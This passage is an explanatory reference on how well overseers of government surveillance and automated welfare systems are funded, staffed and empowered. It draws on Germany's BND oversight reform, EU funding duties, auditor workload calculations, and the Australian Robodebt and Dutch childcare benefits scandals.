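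They required two kinds of oversight. A court-like body decides on the most important steps, such as individual surveillance measures and search terms aimed at dangerous people. Its members must be as independent as judges, many must have long experience as judges, and their written decisions bind the government. An administrative body checks random samples of the whole process on its own initiative, including individual decisions, the design of the data processing and the technical equipment. It needs only a right to object, but it must be able to refer fundamental legal questions to the court-like body.

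The two bodies need different people. A judge can decide whether an application meets the legal conditions, but somebody has to test the BND's filters to find out whether they really remove Germans' phone calls. The court's demands on resources reflect this:

- The overseers have a separate budget and manage their own staff, although others may appoint the court-like panel and the directors.
- Oversight is generally their main occupation, because mostly honorary service is not enough.
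- They understand the BND's work, and where necessary they include specialists in information technology.
- Posts on the court-like body pay enough to attract highly qualified people.
- The overseers can develop their own databases and software if they need them.
- Someone regularly evaluates whether the oversight works in practice.

The most unusual demand is that overseers have their own software. Without it, they can examine a filter only with the agency's tools, so they depend on the agency to reveal its own errors. The court wanted regular evaluation because parliament and the public see little of this oversight and the technology changes quickly.

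The court also said that each body would probably need about the same posts and resources as the Permanent Representative, an official who investigates the intelligence services for a parliamentary oversight panel. In February 2025, 33 people worked for the panel, its representative and a related commission, according to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (2025). If the number was similar in 2020, the two bodies would need about 66 people in total by this benchmark. The judges based the benchmark on a comparable institution instead of calculating it from the amount of work. They avoided inventing a number this way, but the benchmark is sound only if that institution has enough staff itself.

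### The Independent Control Council

The court left the unconstitutional powers in force until the end of 2021 at the latest. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021) records that Parliament passed a new law on 25 March 2021. The Independent Control Council (Unabhängiger Kontrollrat) began work on 1 January 2022. The council combines both kinds of oversight and replaced a panel whose members worked part-time.

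The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021), planned 62 posts, close to the court's benchmark. It estimated that the council would cost 11.6 million euros a year, plus 5 million to set up. The BND expected to spend almost 450 million euros once to adapt its computer systems and about 100 million a year to run them. Those sums cover everything the new law required, not only oversight. But the BND also expected to spend about 20 million euros a year mainly on its internal steering and control mechanisms, well above the council's annual budget. A government that budgets only for the overseer therefore leaves out much of the cost of making a system controllable.

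An overseer's total budget does not reliably show how many experts it employs. Germany's federal budget, the *Bundeshaushaltsplan 2026*, gives the council 14.6 million euros, up from 11.6 million in 2025, but only 2.7 million of this is for staff. That would be about 43,600 euros for each of 62 posts, which seems low when 27 of the planned posts were in the highest civil service grade. The council may have fewer people than planned, or some of its personnel costs may appear elsewhere in the budget. By comparison, the federal data protection commissioner spends 33.7 of its 52.2 million euros on staff.

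*Bedingt kontrollfähig* (Wetzling, 2024) describes other problems that money has not solved. The law lets the BND investigate loosely defined matters such as "hybrid threats", and the BND's applications may contain too little information for the court-like arm to judge whether a measure is proportionate. Some members of that arm indicated that they heard too little about the administrative arm's inspections and had few chances to join them. Two federal judges decided to leave the council in March 2024, partly because they were disappointed with how it worked.

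Wetzling wants the council to have a wider remit and relies partly on dissatisfied members as sources, but the complaint that the council's two arms don't talk to each other is plausible. Judges in the court-like arm have to predict what a surveillance measure will collect, and only later inspections can show whether they were right. Germany has paid for both arms, but the judges can't learn from their mistakes if they don't hear what the inspections find.

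The government now wants the council to do much more. On 12 August 2026, the cabinet adopted a reform of intelligence law that includes the first separate statute for the council, according to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*. The council would have to approve some active operations, such as disabling the infrastructure of state-affiliated hackers. GFF (2026) notes that the draft considerably expands the services' surveillance powers and concentrates oversight in the council. *Germany’s Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026) reports that the bill also creates a legal basis for AI and automation, and that it had gone to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, by 25 August. If parliament passes it, the 2026 budget will be a poor guide to what the council needs.

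Moving oversight to another body can also mean losing expertise. The federal data protection commissioner has supervised the intelligence services for many years. When the government was considering transferring most of this work to the council, she objected in an open letter, the BfDI's *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2024), partly on the grounds that her office's expertise would be lost. She has an interest in keeping the responsibility, but her concern is valid. A law can transfer a task and its funding on a fixed date, but the people who know the agency's systems may not move with them.

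### Duties to fund overseers in EU law

Data protection authorities oversee most tax and benefit systems in the EU. Article 52(4) of the GDPR requires each country to give its authority the staff, technology, money, premises and infrastructure it needs to work effectively. Article 70 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires similar support for the authorities that enforce the Act. It also requires their staff to include enough permanently available people with a thorough understanding of AI technologies, data and fundamental rights. Every two years, governments must report to the European Commission on these authorities' resources and assess whether those resources are adequate.

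Neither law gives a figure, such as a number of auditors per hundred systems. A government can therefore call almost any budget adequate, and an authority that disagrees can only point to the work it has not done. The AI Act does require governments to report their assessment in writing, but they are assessing their own funding decisions. The reporting duty is also of little use where a country has not yet chosen an overseer. Slovakia was still preparing its law on AI supervision in June 2026, although the Act's deadline for naming the authorities was August 2025.

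In 2024, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published interviews with the heads of data protection authorities and with officials responsible for international cooperation and for complaints or investigations. FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reports that most authorities face large numbers of complaints, a growing workload, and a shortage of money and staff. FRA concluded that inadequate resources threaten both the authorities' work and their independence. It also found that mistrust and misunderstandings still make it difficult to supervise public bodies.

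FRA did not analyse the authorities' budgets or count their investigations, and people who run an authority have a reason to say it needs more money. But in 2014, most authorities in an earlier FRA study also described themselves as underfunded and understaffed. They could not afford high-quality specialists or new technology for collecting and analysing evidence. The GDPR's funding duty took effect in 2018, between the two studies. The repeated complaint suggests that this duty has not brought the authorities the money they think they need, although their budgets may have risen, since their tasks also grew.

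Large numbers of complaints are a particular problem for the oversight of automated systems, because people rarely complain about a risk score they have never heard of. An authority has to deal with the complaints it receives, so inspections on its own initiative tend to get whatever staff time is left. A short-staffed authority may therefore spend most of its time on visible problems and neglect those that only it could find.

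Headcounts do not show whether an authority has the right experts either. Around 2020 the browser company Brave criticised governments for underfunding their regulators. According to ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse*, Brave found that only 3 per cent of the 680 staff at Britain's data protection authority, the largest in Europe, focused on technology, or about 20 people. The figure is old, and other employees may also have dealt with technical questions.

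More recent German figures are mixed. The federal data protection commissioner's budget rose by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2026. The federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) received 3 per cent more, but its president told members of parliament that it had cut 18 per cent of its staff, more than 250 posts, during his term. The office had practically no vacancies left, so the government's draft budget for 2026 exempted it from a general cut in posts. An agency that has recruited the specialists it needs has no empty posts to give up, so such a cut forces it to lose people.

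Austria also seems to have had fewer oversight staff than it planned. The Federal Chancellery's *Aufnahme- und Pragmatisierungspolitik 2025* (2025) lists 293 posts at the audit office, apparently against a target of 317, and 87 at the ombudsman against 93. The Chancellery itself was 14 per cent short, so the government was not singling out its oversight bodies.

### How many auditors a country needs

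A simple calculation can show whether an overseer has enough auditors to do its job. Suppose a country's public bodies run 600 automated systems, the overseer has to audit each one every two years, and a thorough audit takes 60 person-days. The overseer then has to complete 300 audits a year, which take 18,000 person-days. If each auditor has 200 working days a year for audits, the overseer needs 90 auditors.

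600 × 60 = 36,000 person-days for one round of audits

36,000 / 2 = 18,000 person-days a year

18,000 / 200 = 90 auditors

With only ten auditors, the overseer has 2,000 working days a year and needs 18 years to audit every system once. By the time the auditors return to the first system, the agency will probably have replaced it. They would still complete about 33 audits a year, so an annual report could make the oversight look adequate.

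The numbers are invented, and a real overseer would have to find out how long its audits take. But even if an audit took only 30 days, the country would need 45 auditors, and ten auditors would need nine years to do the work. The Dutch auditors examine three algorithms a year. At that rate, they would need 144 years to examine the 433 AI systems in their own survey.

The German plans give the Control Council 11.6 million euros for 62 posts, or about 187,000 euros per post, including overheads. At that rate, 90 auditors would cost 16.8 million euros a year, or about 56,000 euros per audit. The estimate is rough because an intelligence overseer probably needs more expensive premises than a body that checks benefits, but its posts also include clerical staff, who earn less than technical auditors. The annual cost is about 0.1 per cent of the 15.8 billion euros in allowances that the Dutch benefits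 office calculates each year. A rich country could afford this, but might find it harder to recruit 90 people who understand both administrative law and data.

### Choosing the riskiest systems

Overseers with too few staff usually audit the riskiest systems first. They may rank systems by how many people each affects, how much harm a mistake could do and how sensitive the data are. This is sensible, because a faulty benefit system can leave families without food, while one for parking permits mostly causes annoyance.

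Suppose the ten auditors fully audit the 40 riskiest of the 600 systems every two years, which takes 1,200 of their 2,000 days a year. Suppose also that 60 systems have a serious fault, and 20 of these are among the 40 riskiest. If the overseer audits only the riskiest systems, it can find at most 20 of the faulty systems and will have no evidence of the other 40.

The auditors could spend their remaining 800 days on 13 systems a year chosen at random from the other 560. In two years they would check 26 and have about an 86 per cent chance of including at least one faulty system. They would probably find only two or so, but that would show them that their ranking had missed something. The reasoning is the same as for random checks of tax returns that the software has not flagged.

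A ranking's accuracy also depends on the information behind it, most of which comes from the agencies. They have an incentive to rate their own systems as low risk, as the Dutch auditors noticed. Simple software can also look harmless. HMRC's child benefit scheme, for example, would not have stood out in a list of advanced systems.

The scheme became much more dangerous when HMRC moved the payroll check, and an overseer that had ranked it after the pilot would not have known about the change. A ranking would stay useful only if agencies reported such changes. An overseer without technologists may distort the selection further by choosing systems its lawyers can assess from paperwork and avoiding those that need testing.

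### Whether a court can enforce funding

The German case shows how people affected by a system can obtain better-funded oversight without suing for it. The complainants argued that the surveillance violated their rights. The court agreed and made properly staffed oversight a condition of keeping the surveillance powers, which would otherwise expire at the end of 2021. The government wanted to keep them, so it had a strong reason to fund the oversight. The Control Council was operating less than 20 months after the judgment. The appeals court in Buenos Aires similarly used the city's facial recognition system as leverage.

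Judges have several reasons to prefer striking down a power to ordering a budget for its oversight. Parliament decides how to spend public money, and a court that hears a case about one overseer does not know what hospitals or schools would lose. The court would also have to decide how many posts are enough and check every year whether the government had filled them with competent people. The Bundesverfassungsgericht left parliament considerable freedom although it set detailed conditions, and it said only that the resources would "probably" match its benchmark. Striking down a power leaves the choice with parliament, which can pay for the oversight or do without the power.

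The method has limits. A court may hesitate to threaten a system that pays benefits to millions of people, because switching it off would hurt the people the judges want to protect. It could instead suspend only the part that selects people for fraud investigations. The Slovak ruling also shows that a condition without a deadline has little practical force. Once a government has met the condition, it can let the overseer's budget shrink again, and somebody then has to bring a new case. A complaint against the new German law was already pending in February 2024, according to Wetzling.

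An oversight body would often struggle to sue the government for funding. It is usually part of the state, so it may have no right to take the government to court. Even if it has that right, it would be suing the people who propose its next budget.

In the EU, the Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice for breaking the GDPR, and can seek financial penalties if the government ignores the judgment. Such actions led to the three rulings on the independence of data protection authorities. Brave asked the Commission to intervene over funding too, but that case would be harder to prove. Judges can read in a statute who may dismiss a commissioner, but they need to know the workload to decide whether ten auditors are too few. A calculation showing that one round of audits takes 18 years would be useful evidence.

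The Austrian ruling also shows that a government could control an authority's money without breaking the older EU rules. The Court of Justice accepted that the authority's budget could be part of a ministry's budget, as long as the allocation of staff and equipment did not stop the authority from acting independently. The GDPR now requires a separate public budget, which lets outsiders see how much the authority gets but not how much it asked for.

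German budget law fills this gap for some institutions. If the finance ministry leaves out posts that such an institution has requested, the government must attach a list of them to the draft budget. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Anlage gem. § 28 Abs. 3 BHO zum Entwurf des Bundeshaushalts 2027*, for example, lists additional posts that the Bundesrat had requested and the draft left out. Members of parliament can then restore the posts, or at least know which ones they are declining to fund. The draft budget first sent to parliament lacked this annex, and the government had to supply it afterwards. The duty costs almost nothing, and other countries could easily introduce it for data protection authorities.

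### Charging agencies and suppliers

A government could also make agencies pay for audits of their systems. The overseer's income would then grow with the number of systems, and an agency that wanted new software would have to budget for auditing it. Taxpayers would pay either way, but an agency facing a bill of 56,000 euros every two years might reconsider a system that it expected to save very little.

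An overseer that depends on fees loses income when it orders an agency to stop using a system. Agencies would also have a financial reason to describe software as a spreadsheet and leave it off the list. Parliament can avoid the first problem by setting the fees in law, collecting them centrally and paying the overseer a fixed budget whatever it finds. Agencies should not choose their own auditors, because an auditor might be lenient to get the next contract. To discourage agencies from hiding systems, the overseer would need to compare their lists with public contracts and could charge more for any unlisted system it finds.

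Charging suppliers makes most sense when many public bodies use the same product. If twenty cities use one program, twenty full audits would cost about 1.12 million euros, and most would repeat the same tests. A single audit would cost 56,000 euros, which the supplier would presumably add to its prices, at 2,800 euros per city. That audit would not cover each city's data and procedures, where mistakes like HMRC's arise. If a local check of these took ten days, it would cost about 9,400 euros per city, bringing the total for all twenty to around 243,000 euros, about a fifth of the cost of separate full audits.

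## Two failures of existing oversight: Australian welfare debts and Dutch childcare benefits

A country can have most of the overseers described so far and still let a harmful system run for years. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that government lawyers had questioned before the scheme began. In the Netherlands, the tax administration drove thousands of families into debt by reclaiming their childcare benefits. Both countries had an ombudsman, a data protection authority and independent judges, and some of these overseers examined the systems while they were causing harm.

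### How income averaging created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. Under that law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office only a total, often for the whole financial year. The Robodebt software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

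Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. She reports all this correctly. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, and the software assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 (an invented rule), the software calculates that she was entitled to only 100 dollars a fortnight. It raises a debt of 5,200 dollars, which is 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty brings this to 5,720 dollars, although she owes nothing.

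Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, staff seldom used it, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed. They also investigated only about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, wrote in its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 old discrepancies with as little staff time as possible. Recipients now had to disprove the software's figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

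If someone did not reply to the department's letter, the software averaged their income. Some letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide later gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

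The department had good reason to expect wrong debts. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but such a clear warning is rare before a system starts, and it stayed inside the department that wanted the system.

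### What Cabinet did not know

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A paper that went to the minister, Scott Morrison, in February 2015 still said that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed that the two departments should develop the plan. But the version that reached Cabinet's budget committee on 25 March did not mention averaging. The committee approved this version, which said that no legislation was necessary and that officials would assess income as before.

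The plan had not changed. Human Services had dealt with the legal objection by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from the text. Asking parliament to change the law would have meant altering, years later, the terms on which people had received their benefits, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. It would also have risked savings that the government badly wanted.

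The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a Human Services manager, Mark Withnell, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared Morrison and three senior officials of corruption.

Cabinet had the power to refuse the scheme but did not have the legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that any advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation must go to Cabinet with the proposal. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process. The rule would have put the 2014 advice before Cabinet, but it does less about a department that avoids asking its lawyers, as Human Services did before the launch.

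### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal departments, opened an inquiry on 10 January 2017. Six days later his staff met officials from both departments. The Social Services officials present knew about the 2014 advice and did not mention it.

Their department then obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote, without citing any statute or case, that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis, the department sent only this opinion. The office asked again after noticing that the February 2015 paper, which Human Services had sent it, mentioned a change in the law. Social Services then produced the 2014 advice too, but falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found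 that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised how the department had introduced the system, but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available and did not question whether averaging was lawful. Human Services officials had treated its wording as negotiable. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence to the Royal Commission suggesting that they "effectively co-wrote" it.

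The deception only partly explains this result. By March the Ombudsman's office had two legal opinions that contradicted each other and an explanation that made little sense, since recipients had always been able to correct the income figure. It could have compelled officials to answer questions and produce documents, entered the department's premises, or paid for an independent legal opinion, but it did none of these. Like the Bulgarian surveillance bureau, it asked the agency in writing and largely accepted the reply.

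The report probably made matters worse than if there had been no inquiry. For more than two years, ministers and officials cited it against critics as proof that the scheme was lawful. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission concluded that the report had given Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy".

The Ombudsman's office had another chance in early 2019, when it drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report. The new head of Human Services objected that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that commenting on it might influence a pending court case. The Ombudsman removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government solicitors advised the department that the claimant in that case had good prospects. Nobody told the Ombudsman, whose report appeared without the section.

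### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. Justice Emilios Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Other counts are lower, but by every count the department repeatedly lost on the same point.

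In March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered. Its lawyers then found no error in his ruling and no grounds for appeal.

The department applied such rulings only to the person concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this because the tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so later claimants could not rely on them. An appeal would have led to a public hearing at the second level. In May 2018 a department lawyer advised against appealing, partly because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

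Each successful appeal therefore gave the department a reason to settle only that claimant's account. In a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), Carney estimates that such appeals corrected 0.05 per cent of the wrong debts, or one in 2,000. The example at the start of this reference, in which an invented agency corrected 3 per cent of its errors on appeal, looks optimistic by comparison.

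Carney later made his objections public. In AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), he wrote that the government was "completely wrong in law" and had avoided defending its position before the tribunal. His criticism, and a ruling that relied on it, prompted the Department of Social Services to seek advice from the private law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm replied in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

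### Other checks on Robodebt

Several other bodies could have raised the alarm.

| Body | What it knew or was doing | What it could do | Why it did not stop the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Legal Services Coordination, which monitors departments' legal work | In early 2017 it suspected a significant legal issue | Ask for a report, but not compel one | The chief counsel of Human Services said there was no such issue, and the office did not ask Social Services |
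| Information Commissioner, the data protection authority | Had 4.7 million dollars over four years to oversee a related data-matching programme | Investigate, compel documents and make enforceable rulings | It chose narrow assessments, which gave it no power to compel documents |
| Tax office | Supplied the income data and from late 2016 asked how Human Services was using them | Refuse to share data unlawfully | It kept supplying data, and the government later argued that it need not know exactly how they were used |
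| PwC, a consultancy | In 2017 it wrote a critical report on the scheme | Advise the department | The department never took delivery of the nearly finished report |
| Administrative Review Council | Had the task of watching over administrative decision-making | Inquire and report to the attorney-general | The government had stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget |

The last row is the clearest example of oversight lacking money. The budget that introduced Robodebt also ended funding for a body that, in Kyrou's view, would probably have called publicly for the scheme to stop.

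### How litigation ended the scheme

On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it within days and eventually reduced it to zero, which left the court with no dispute to decide. It tried the same with Deanna Amato, who sued in June. According to the University of Sydney (2023), her case continued because the department would not pay interest on the money it had already taken from her. That helped bring about the first court ruling on the scheme, which had been running for four years.

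Masterton's case had also led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser after the attorney-general. The department took five months to send him the question. On 24 September 2019 he advised that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The responsible minister received the advice five weeks later, and on 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The Amato case ended in a settlement, with a court declaration to the same effect.

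On the day of the announcement, lawyers filed a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. The Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose an important part of the case, and ministers then agreed in May 2020 to refund debts based on averaging. The government refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling 1.751 billion dollars. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to begin.

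Robodebt also failed in its aim of saving money. The government had budgeted for it to save 4.8 billion dollars. It saved an estimated 406 million and cost 971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of 565 million, not counting most of the compensation.

### Compensation and reform in Australia

The Royal Commission's evidence of what officials had known gave victims grounds to seek more compensation, and a judge approved a second settlement in June 2026. It is the largest in an Australian class action and brings the government's costs from the lawsuits to more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are to receive payments, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September parliament passed a law exempting the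 payments from tax and income tests, so they do not reduce anyone's benefits. The company that financed the lawsuit was meanwhile appealing over its share.

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal and now leads the new one, described five changes meant to prevent a repeat of the welfare debt failure. The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can issue decisions that other members must consider. The Administrative Review Council has also been restored.

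These changes address the weaknesses fairly precisely. Kyrou believes the new tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a decision by the senior panel. Cancelling the debt, as in Masterton's case, is one way to do so. The duty to report patterns is harder to evade because it depends on what the tribunal sees across many cases, not on any one claimant continuing a dispute.

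The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness and bias. Even with the tribunal reforms, the tribunal reviews only the debts that people appeal, whereas an auditor could recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips.

### Dutch childcare benefits: the recovery rule and the risk model

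The Dutch affair began with a stricter reading of the law. The state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, parents pay the rest, and the tax administration's benefits office settles the final amount afterwards. For years, the office reclaimed the whole year's benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their full share.

A mother whose childcare cost 12,000 euros a year might have received 10,000 from the state and paid 2,000 herself. If she could document only 1,500 euros of her share, a proportionate rule might have required her to repay a few hundred euros, but the all-or-nothing rule required her to repay all 10,000. The office also refused an ordinary payment plan to parents it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence, a label it applied very freely, and some families lost their homes.

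A risk model trained on earlier cases scored applications for childcare benefit and passed those with the highest scores to officials for checking. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The office also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency, and in some fraud investigations it selected people by nationality. Sofia Ranchordas (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, counts both this affair and Robodebt among the scandals in which agencies punished thousands of people as potential fraudsters, though they had never intended fraud.

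The rule and the model did different kinds of harm. A proportionate rule would have limited how much money parents could lose to a false suspicion, even if the model discriminated. Under the existing rule, some parents would have received a demand for 10,000 euros over a gap of 500 euros even if the model had been perfectly fair and had not singled out foreigners.

### What the Dutch overseers did

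Parents appealed, but the courts mostly upheld the office's decisions. The Netherlands' highest court for such disputes, a division of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it changed course and held that the law allowed the office to reduce a benefit in proportion. Parliament had not amended the relevant provisions in the meantime, so the law had apparently always allowed this. The judges later acknowledged that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

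The Australian tribunal usually got the law right, but its rulings applied only to the individual claimant. The Dutch court could have ended the rule with a single judgment and instead gave the benefits office a legal justification for it.

Warnings reached the office well before 2019. In March 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. That August the National Ombudsman reported on more than 200 families from the same group, criticised their harsh treatment and called for compensation. Unlike his Australian counterpart, he reached the right conclusion, but he could only make recommendations, and the office did not pay. The affair came to national attention only after two members of parliament asked persistent questions and the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster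 RTL reported on it.

The Dutch data protection authority had the strongest formal powers, since it could ban processing and impose fines. In July 2020 it reported that the office had unlawfully kept data on Dutch citizens' dual nationality and had used nationality in a discriminatory way in both the risk model and its fraud investigations. It fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in 2021, and another 3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. By then the office had stopped using nationality in the model. The fines established what had happened, but they came too late to protect the parents and moved money from one part of the state to another.

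In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax administration and ministers, but also parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, though its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government.

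Dutch compensation has been slow. The government promised each affected parent at least 30,000 euros, and about 69,000 people had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses. In Australia the basic repayment could go ahead quickly because tax records and debt files showed whom to refund and how much, whereas Dutch officials have to work out how a wrong demand years ago affected a family's work, housing and health.

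### Powers, money and tools in the two cases

A lack of powers only partly explains these failures. The Australian Ombudsman could have compelled evidence but did not, and the Information Commissioner chose a procedure without compulsory powers although a stronger one was available. The Dutch court had all the power it needed. But neither ombudsman could order an agency to do anything, and no Australian body other than a court could stop the whole scheme.

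Funding mattered in some cases. The Administrative Review Council lost its funding, and the Royal Commission asked the government to consider legal aid services' work on Robodebt when it next set their funding. But an independent legal opinion would have cost the Ombudsman very little compared with the scheme's cost of 971 million dollars, and the Information Commissioner accomplished little despite having dedicated funding for data matching. A larger budget would not obviously have changed either outcome.

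The shortage of tools, or the failure to use them, was more serious. In Australia, nobody outside Human Services recalculated a sample of debts, though a few dozen files with payslips would have shown that most averaged debts were wrong. Nobody publicly compared the tribunal's rulings. In the Netherlands, judges saw parents one at a time, and a single file cannot show that an agency selects foreigners more often.

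All three conditions from the Slovak ruling concern what an overseer is able to do. Robodebt suggests that some overseers must also be willing to challenge a department. The Royal Commission thought successive Ombudsmen had hesitated to use their powers when the circumstances clearly called for it.

### Did politics and harsh law cause the harm?

The overseers may have made little difference. On this view, both governments wanted to be tough on welfare fraud, the law or its interpretation followed that aim, and no watchdog could have restrained them.

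Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and officials knew that ministers expected savings. When the errors became public in early 2017, the government attacked its critics in the media instead of stopping the scheme. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that preventing a repetition "will depend on the will of the government of the day". She also wrote that the evidence of welfare fraud was minuscule. Dutch politicians had likewise demanded a crackdown after a scandal in 2013 over Bulgarian gangs claiming benefits.

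But the explanation does not fit both countries equally well. Australian law required officials to use actual fortnightly income, so the law was not harsh on the point that mattered. The scheme broke that law and survived because officials hid the breach. If political will had been enough to sustain the scheme, officials would not have needed to remove the word "averaging" from the Cabinet paper or withhold the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman.

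The end of the scheme is also hard to explain by politics alone, because the same coalition was in power and still wanted the money. According to the head of the department, the minister's reaction to the Solicitor-General's advice was to "double down" and look for other data to find debts. But he stopped the averaging within two months of the advice because he could no longer claim it was lawful. A clear ruling in 2017 would probably have had a similar effect.

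Such a ruling would have spared most of the victims. The department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people by late January 2017, and it eventually refunded about 381,000 people. The second figure leaves out those who had never paid anything, so the two are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that roughly three quarters of the victims received their debts after the Ombudsman and the tribunal had started looking directly at the problem.

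Better oversight might not have prevented Robodebt. If Cabinet had seen the legal advice, it might have dropped the plan or asked parliament to legalise averaging. If parliament had agreed, the debts would have been just as unfair, and an ombudsman or tribunal that checked only for legality would have had to accept them. An auditor could still have published how often averaging misstated people's income, and voters could have judged the policy on that basis.

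The Netherlands came closer to this situation, so the political explanation is stronger there. If the data protection authority had inspected the risk model early, it could have ended the use of nationality years sooner, but only parliament and the courts had authority over how much parents had to repay. The court's change of interpretation in 2019 shows that the law was harsh partly because the court, itself an overseer, had read it that way.

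Many Dutch scholars responded to the affair by calling for more individual treatment and more discretion for officials. Ranchordas considers this unrealistic as a general solution because it conflicts with consistency and efficiency, and she would keep tailor-made decisions exceptional. The all-or-nothing rule supports her view, because replacing it with a proportionate rule would have protected all the parents, including those who never wrote back, while letting officials make exceptions might have rescued some of those who argued their case well.
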